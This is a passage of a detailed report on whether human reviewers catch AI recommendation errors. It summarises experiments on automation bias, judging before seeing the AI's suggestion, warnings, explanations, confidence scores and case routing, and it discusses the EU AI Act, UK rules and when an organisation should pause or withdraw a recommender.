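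*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how an experiment can measure the AI's effect on both kinds of mistake. The experiment randomly selects the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The two groups of cases should then contain the same share of defendants who would behave well if released without bail. If showing the recommendation leads the judge to release 30 more defendants without bail who then behave well, it must also have prevented 30 needless bail orders.

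The table gives an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then offended (mistake) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Released without bail, did not offend (correct) | 500 | 530 | +30 |
| Needless bail order (mistake) | unknown | unknown | −30 |

Showing the recommendation prevents 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases, or 4 percentage points, but the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown. If a needless bail order is half as serious as a mistaken release, the second change counts as 15 instead of 30.

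The method works only if the recommendation affects defendants through the judge's decision alone. This condition might fail if a defendant learned of a high risk score and behaved differently. The method also requires that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with about 1,900 cases. The recommendations, which came from a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only about 6 points, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%. The 75.5% rate alone would therefore overstate her reliance on the recommendations.

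The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the method can give only a range for how the formula's accuracy would have compared with the judge's. The range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent offences. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a different algorithm and found the reverse for most of the judges in their study, so an organisation cannot assume that either result applies to its own system.

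## Changing the review process so that more errors are caught

An organisation that can measure its catch rate and false rejection rate can also test whether a change to the review process improves them. It needs to track both, because many changes make reviewers reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A reviewer who sees the AI's suggestion first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If she has to record her own answer first, a wrong suggestion should show up as a disagreement and prompt her to look again. The heart-sound study used this form of cognitive forcing.

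*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants faced one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

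| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing. If those rough figures held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so judging first may have worked no better than a 30-second wait.

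Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the order of the steps in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge whether each defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own assessment, which was wrong on the last of three cases. One group gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgement after it had left the screen. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong.

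| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was right | 66% | 37% |
| Rejected the AI's assessment | 86% | 80% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment on screen was right | 43% | 34% |

Judging first produced much better answers, but many people abandoned them once they saw the AI's assessment. The remaining difference, 43% against 34%, is not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

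Of the 150 participants in the first experiment, 25 accepted the wrong assessment, 58 chose the right answer and 67 chose "medium", halfway between the two. The catch rate was therefore 83%, but only 46% of those who rejected the assessment chose the right answer (the repair rate). An organisation that counted only rejections would think the review had gone well.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors to judge skin images either before or after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Those who saw the diagnosis first later reconsidered each image with it hidden. Here too, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either the public or the doctors.

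Xu and colleagues nonetheless recommend judging first, because seeing the AI's answer first tended to make more participants "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. The deferential share rose by an average of 8 points among the public, which was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among doctors was 19 points, in those who read explanations written by a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department about the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also concludes that doctors catch AI errors by thinking for themselves first. But the measure of deference is crude. Each member of the public saw only two wrong diagnoses, so someone who guessed on both would count as deferential a quarter of the time.

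### Why the results on judging first conflict

The findings conflict partly because researchers measured different things. When people judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion, a wrong suggestion can't affect their first answer. Their final decision improves only if they keep that answer, and in the heart-sound study, doctors who judged first gave up correct answers and did no better than the others. Another reason is that Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with a design in which people were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement.

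The effect of a review process also seems to depend on the people and the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants, particularly those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. By contrast, Agudo and colleagues report that in Green and Chen's bail and loan experiments, accuracy was highest when people made a prediction before seeing the model's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

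A reviewer who judges first has to work out every case from scratch, which uses up much of the time a recommender would save. She may also become attached to her answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that on some questions about long texts, people seemed to override correct suggestions because they had already formed a strong opinion.

Judging first might be more useful if someone other than the reviewer settled the disagreements. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee should examine any disagreement. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the AI was wrong on 130 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer working alone on 220, and both on 67, so they would disagree on 216. If an auditor settled all of these correctly, the 67 shared errors would remain, because the auditor would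 not see cases on which the reviewer and the AI agreed. A real auditor would also get some of the disputed cases wrong, since they tend to be hard.

### Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Warning reviewers about AI errors takes much less effort than getting a second judgement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, which build on earlier work at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI gave suggestions on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, always on samples with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they made errors on the ten samples where the AI was wrong.

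| Experiment | What participants read | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
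| | The same warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that organisations should emphasise an AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the group told the AI was "20% wrong" and the group told it was "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The warning did not seem to cause false rejections, since all three groups did about equally well on samples where the AI was right.

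The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. Both AI-assisted groups in the third experiment made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the warned group's error rate fell to 15% and the unwarned group's to 24%, compared with 6% among people who had never had its help. Only the unwarned group's rate was still significantly higher than that 6%. The warning may therefore have helped participants stop repeating the AI's mistakes after it was switched off.

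People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still follow its wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, the group that was told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet followed its wrong suggestions most often. A warning gives reviewers a reason to check but does not identify which suggestions are wrong. The online experiments lasted only about 14 minutes, so they cannot show whether a warning still works after a reviewer has seen it every day for months.

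### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation is most likely to help a reviewer catch errors if it makes checking a suggestion easier than working out the answer from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this. If the accounts recommender highlights the word "station" as its reason for suggesting "travel", the clerk can see that the word comes from a café's name rather than a train journey. A paragraph about how often staff buy things while travelling would sound reasonable but give her nothing to check.

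Xu and colleagues found that fluent explanations can make errors harder to catch. They asked members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The table shows how the AI's help changed the participants' accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Also a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
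| Also similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Also an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Adding a written explanation to the diagnosis and score raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By these figures, the explanation raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors. An organisation should therefore be wary of such explanations if missed errors are especially harmful.

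The doctors in the study lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, which Columbia DBMI attributes to their expertise. But their task was harder, and without the AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more often, which suggests that expertise did help.

Other experiments found that explanations made little difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation of it. After the explanation, their accuracy was unchanged at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and had fallen from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, and more detailed displays of the advice did not help them tell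 the two apart. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis which found that explanations had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI.

Specialists may benefit when an explanation refers to things they can inspect. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to their experience. However, *AI Consilium* cites research in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even with visual explanations.

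### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which showing the score brought people's trust closer to the model's real reliability. But the score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the suggestions shown with 90% confidence should be right.

Suppose the accounts recommender displays 95% confidence on a group of suggestions, but only 80% of them are right. A clerk who skims everything above 90% would skim a group with four times as many errors as the score implies. An organisation can correct the scores by grouping past cases with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of that group that was right. It has to repeat this when the recommender or the mix of cases changes.

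Even an accurate confidence score can reduce checking. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people less likely to catch the AI's rare high-confidence mistakes. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference.

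### Choosing which cases people review

Instead of showing every suggestion to a reviewer, an organisation can let the AI decide some cases and send people the rest, with or without the AI's assessment. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for choosing between these options when there are two possible answers, such as true and false. It works as follows:

1. Turn the AI's scores into calibrated probabilities, so that x is the chance that a statement is true.
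2. Show people these probabilities on cases with known answers, and measure how often people are right at each value of x. Call this V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. Let the AI decide wherever it does better, and give people the other cases.

As a formula, the AI should decide when

**max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)**

They call V a "sufficient statistic" because it is the only information about human behaviour the method needs. V also determines how precise the displayed probability should be. Suppose people are right 80% of the time when they see a probability of 10% or 90%, but 60% of the time when they see 50%. If half the cases are at 10% and half at 90%, showing the exact figures gives 80% accuracy, while describing all of them as 50% gives 60%. Full disclosure is best whenever V curves upwards in this way. If precise figures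 made people stop thinking, V could curve downwards, and a vaguer message would then work better.

To estimate V, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, based on material from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. The average times in the table include statements decided by the AI, which count as zero.

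| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
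| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |

Showing people the AI's probability made them more accurate than they were alone, but no better than the AI. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy and more than halved the time. On the remaining cases, hiding the AI's probability made no significant difference. An organisation might therefore prefer to hide it, to get independent human answers to compare with the AI's. The method's predictions for all five arrangements were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

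The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true. People working without the AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the cases where the AI was confident were also easier for them. Nobody reviews the cases the AI decides, so the organisation still needs to check a random sample of them for mistakes. If the law requires a person to review every decision, the organisation may not be able to automate any cases. In that situation, showing one of three rough probabilities would have worked as well here as showing the exact one.

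The result changed when Agarwal and colleagues combined their original curve with assessments from a better AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access. They predicted 86.4% accuracy for the AI alone, 83.0% if people judged every statement with its help, and 86.7% under the best arrangement, in which people would judge 13.9% of statements. These predictions assume that people would respond to a probability from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o. If so, having people review every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points.

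### Equal effort for accepting and rejecting

An organisation can remove the incentive to accept AI suggestions by making it equally quick to reject them. It could drop the form that reviewers fill in when they reject a suggestion, or also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. With the Home Office's immigration tool, by contrast, caseworkers have to explain only rejections.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and wrong. This suggests that making accepting and rejecting take equal effort would raise the catch rate a little but also raise the false rejection rate. But in the guilt experiments by Agudo and colleagues, most people rejected the AI's wrong assessments even though confirming an assessment took one click and changing it took longer. Those experiments did not include a version with equal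 effort, so their results cannot show how many more people would have rejected the wrong assessments.

### Workload limits

A limit on cases per hour or per day should help if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or rushed, but the evidence for this is indirect. The experiments on time pressure described earlier had mixed results. Participants in the fact-checking experiment showed no clear decline over a typical session of 44 minutes. They became faster after about 25 statements and, if anything, slightly more accurate. However, we can infer little from such a short session about how reviewers perform in the last hour of a working day.

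To test a workload limit, an organisation can reduce reviewers' workload on randomly chosen days instead of relying on days that happen to be quiet. It could also reduce the workload by letting the AI decide the cases where human review does not improve the decision. The fact-checking experiment did not test whether reviewers would use the time saved to check the remaining cases more carefully.

### Practice on known errors

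Reviewers can practise on past cases where the recommender was wrong and learn the right answer after each one. The most direct evidence is Skitka's follow-up experiment, in which teaching people about the two kinds of error cut errors of commission by about a third but did not reduce errors of omission.

Practising the task without wrong suggestions seems to give reviewers little protection against them later. Vicente and Matute's participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before they could start, and those who then worked alone made few errors. In the third experiment, participants who worked with an AI misclassified about a third of the samples for which its suggestion was wrong.

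Feedback does not guarantee improvement either. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the right answer after every statement but kept giving the AI's confident assessments too little weight. Practice should therefore mix wrong suggestions with right ones, so that reviewers also learn when to accept. The organisation should then test reviewers on errors they have not seen before, because they may remember the answers to the practice cases.

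## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw the recommender

Before improving its review process, an organisation should check that review is the right arrangement. It can let people decide every case without the AI, let the AI decide every case, have people review the AI's suggestions, or split the cases between people and the AI. To choose, it needs to compare the final accuracy of each arrangement on the same set of cases.

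### How the best arrangement changes as the AI improves

Suppose an office must pay or refuse 1,000 expense claims each month, 800 routine and 200 unusual. Staff working alone are right on 92% of the routine claims and 80% of the unusual ones. When they review AI suggestions on routine claims, they catch 70% of the wrong suggestions and reject 2% of the right ones. On unusual claims, they catch 45% of the wrong suggestions and reject 5% of the right ones. In the split arrangement, the AI decides the routine claims and staff decide the unusual ones without seeing a suggestion.

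The table gives the final accuracy for four successive versions of the AI.

| AI accuracy (routine / unusual claims) | Staff alone | AI alone | Staff review the AI | Split | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 50% | 89.6% | 66.0% | 85.7% | 72.0% | Staff alone |
| 90% / 70% | 89.6% | 86.0% | 92.2% | 88.0% | Review |
| 99% / 70% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 95.2% | Split |
| 99% / 95% | 89.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 95.2% | AI alone |

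The weakest AI makes staff less accurate than they are alone, because they accept too many of its mistakes. Once the AI is right on 90% of routine claims, staff do better with it than without it. At 99%, the AI is past the break-even point (about 97% for these rates), so staff add more errors than they remove when they check routine claims. On unusual claims, staff are right 80% of the time with or without this version's suggestions. Letting the AI decide routine claims alone while staff handle the unusual ones is therefore more accurate overall than having staff review every claim. It also leaves staff 200 claims to handle instead of 1,000.

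The example assumes that staff behaviour doesn't change. If people checked less carefully as the AI improved, review would lose its advantage sooner. A split also needs a rule for sorting the claims. In the third row, the split would still beat review unless the rule wrongly sent more than about half of the unusual claims to the AI.

### Is an aid that is right less than 70% of the time worse than none?

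A well-known rule of thumb is that an automated aid tends to harm people's performance if it is less than about 70% reliable. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon of 16 studies in which people did tasks such as flying, driving and searching displays for targets, with and without an imperfect aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method. In every study, people could see the raw information for themselves and had some warning or experience of the aid's errors. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

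Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because those studies had no usable comparison with unaided work, added three others and measured the size of each effect. They estimated a crossing point of 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without them, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

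An unreliable aid can do harm because people still use it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better without it.

No single threshold can apply everywhere, because the answer depends on how well people do alone. Call that accuracy h. When there are two possible answers, final accuracy with the aid is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r, and this exceeds h when

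**a > (h − r) ÷ (1 − f − r)**

The reviewer in an earlier example was right 78% of the time alone, caught 32% of wrong suggestions and rejected 2% of right ones. The recommender must be right more than 70% of the time for her to do better with it than alone. With the same catch and false rejection rates, that threshold is 88% for someone who is right 90% of the time alone and 42% for someone who is right 60% of the time. Rein and colleagues make a similar point about air traffic controllers, whose performance is already high. Most participants in their 12 studies were not experts.

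Whether a recommender meets the threshold also depends on how an organisation counts correct answers. Rein and colleagues assessed a system that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. When they counted every pair of aircraft that passed at a safe distance without a warning as a correct answer, the best version was 96% reliable, far above the threshold. When they left those pairs out, it was 19% reliable, far below the threshold.

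### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Wickens and Dixon compared aided people with unaided people. A harder test is whether people and AI together do better than the more accurate of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both tests to 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

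People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed people alone where people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one research team illustrate the difference. The AI was 73% accurate on both, and both used the same design and participant pool.

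| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* adds that reviewers want to contribute something, underestimate the AI's accuracy and tend to trust human judgement more.

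In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply fairly directly to ordinary review. Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

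*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis, covers 420 papers on generative AI published up to October 2026, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The synthesis also relied on AI agents for searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

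Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular office. But the averages do show why an organisation that finds the AI helped its staff should also compare their performance using the AI with that of the AI working alone.

### What the Swedish mammography trial did differently

The Swedish trial of about 106,000 women is a strong example of AI improving human decisions. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. These percentages account for cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. They also did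 44% fewer readings with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

The trial does not contradict the two syntheses, because it compared people using AI with people alone. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the combination beat the AI. But its process also differed from simply showing a suggestion to a reviewer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

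- The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. In earlier studies with the same software, the top score had covered 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, so the second readings went where they were most likely to matter.
- Radiologists read each image before turning on the AI's marks, although they could see the risk score from the start.
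- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.
- The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. This made the AI's strongest warnings harder to dismiss.

The AI therefore determined how much human attention each case received, but a person still read every mammogram. Since the trial tested all these features together, it can't show which produced the gain. All the readings took place at one hospital unit with one AI system, but programmes elsewhere have had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's programme and from 5.7 to 6.7 in a German study of about 463,000 women,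 though neither was a randomised trial.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, who helped run the bail and loan experiments described earlier, argues that requiring human review can do harm by making weak tools seem acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably oversee algorithms. The policies still let agencies adopt tools that nobody would trust to decide alone. When something goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the employee who accepted the recommendation.

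Green describes a case in which police arrested a man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even an officer who rejected 90% of its wrong matches and accepted every right one would accept about ten wrong matches for every four right ones. No realistic level of care would have made the system's matches a sound basis for arrests.

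Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

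There are still good reasons to keep people involved. They may know something the AI does not. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores because they had heard the caller's allegations, a case Green acknowledges as an exception. People may also perform better than the tool, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did for missed court dates and new violent offences.

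Appeals are another reason. An official reviewing a complaint does not have to notice the error unprompted, and the person affected can supply facts that neither the AI nor the first reviewer had, but appeals help only people who file them. A person who loses a benefit may also reasonably want an official to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Wanting this is compatible with Green's argument if responsibility rests with someone who can change or stop the tool.

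These arguments justify giving people a role, but they don't show that reviewers catch enough errors. An organisation still has to measure that.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, which developers must state in the instructions. It also requires them to guard against feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for the system or a minimum share of its errors that reviewers must catch.

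Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

The Act became law in August 2024 and originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should confirm which date applies to its type of system.

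In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the earlier Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must inform them and allow them to comment, ask for a person to intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as health data.

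Under the UK rules, decisions that an AI makes alone in routine cases may need these safeguards, even when splitting cases between the AI and a reviewer is the most accurate option. A reviewer who is genuinely involved in every decision may satisfy the legal test but catch few errors, so an organisation that complies with the law still needs to measure the catch rate.

### Setting limits before launch

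An organisation should first decide the highest final error rate it will accept, with a lower limit for the most harmful errors. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to agree how much risk they will tolerate, ideally with board approval. It scores each risk by likelihood and impact, and classes anything with a probability below 5% as rare. This scale works better when applied to a month or year of decisions than to a single one. A 3% chance of error on one expense claim would count as rare, but an office that handles 1,000 claims a month should expect about 30 wrong decisions.

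The organisation can then test all four arrangements on a sample of cases with known answers and discard any that exceed the limits or break the law. If people alone do best, it should not deploy the recommender. If the recommender helps only with some types of case, the organisation should restrict it to those.

If staff are going to review suggestions, they need a minimum catch rate. For a maximum final error rate E, this is

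**minimum r = [1 − (E − a·f) ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ c**

Review must also remove more errors than it adds, which sets a second minimum. The table gives both minimums for a 6% limit, assuming a 2% false rejection rate and full repair.

| Suggestion accuracy | Catch rate needed to stay within 6% error | Catch rate needed for review to reduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 8% |
| 87% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 58% | 18% |
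| 95% | 18% | 38% |
| 99% | any | impossible |

Reviewers have to meet the higher of the two figures. With a weak recommender, the error limit sets the higher figure. At 95% accuracy, accepting every suggestion would meet the limit, but reviewers have to catch 38% of errors to be worth having. At 99%, even catching every error would not make up for rejecting 2% of correct suggestions, so the office should reduce false rejections or let the AI decide.

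A limited trial should come before full use, with a stopping rule agreed in advance. The Swedish researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled and required a detection rate above 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued.

### When to pause and who decides

Once the recommender is in use, the organisation should pause it, or restrict it to safer cases, if any of the following happens:

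- The catch rate on planted errors falls below the minimum.
- A blind check of recent decisions finds a final error rate above the limit.
- The acceptance rate changes sharply within a few days and nobody can explain why.
- An error of a kind the organisation has defined as serious reaches a real person.
- The supplier changes the model, or the office starts to receive a different mix of cases. Here the pause lasts until staff have repeated the tests.

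A catch-rate test needs enough planted errors to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose staff normally catch 70% of planted errors and the minimum is 58%. With 20 planted errors a month, the result would fall below the minimum by chance about one month in nine. If the true catch rate dropped to 50%, the office would miss the drop about one month in four. With 100 planted errors a month, false alarms would occur in fewer than 1% of months, and the office would miss the same drop in about 7%.

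Any reviewer should be able to stop using the AI's suggestions for a type of case where they seem to be wrong, and report the problem. One named manager, with a deputy, should be able to pause the whole system without asking the supplier or whoever is responsible for productivity targets. In a government department, the manager could be the AI governance officer whom the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends as leader of the risk team. The manager should not wait for reviewers to complain, since most doctors in the heart-sound study did not notice that their AI was failing. A different person should approve the restart, after new tests show that the system is back within its limits.

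A pause is practical only if people can take over the work. In the split arrangement described above, staff normally decide 200 claims a month, and a pause would give them 1,000. The office should decide in advance which claims can wait and who will help, and give staff some routine claims every month to keep them in practice. If the repaired recommender still exceeds the limits in every arrangement the law allows, the office should withdraw it rather than rely on telling reviewers to be more careful.
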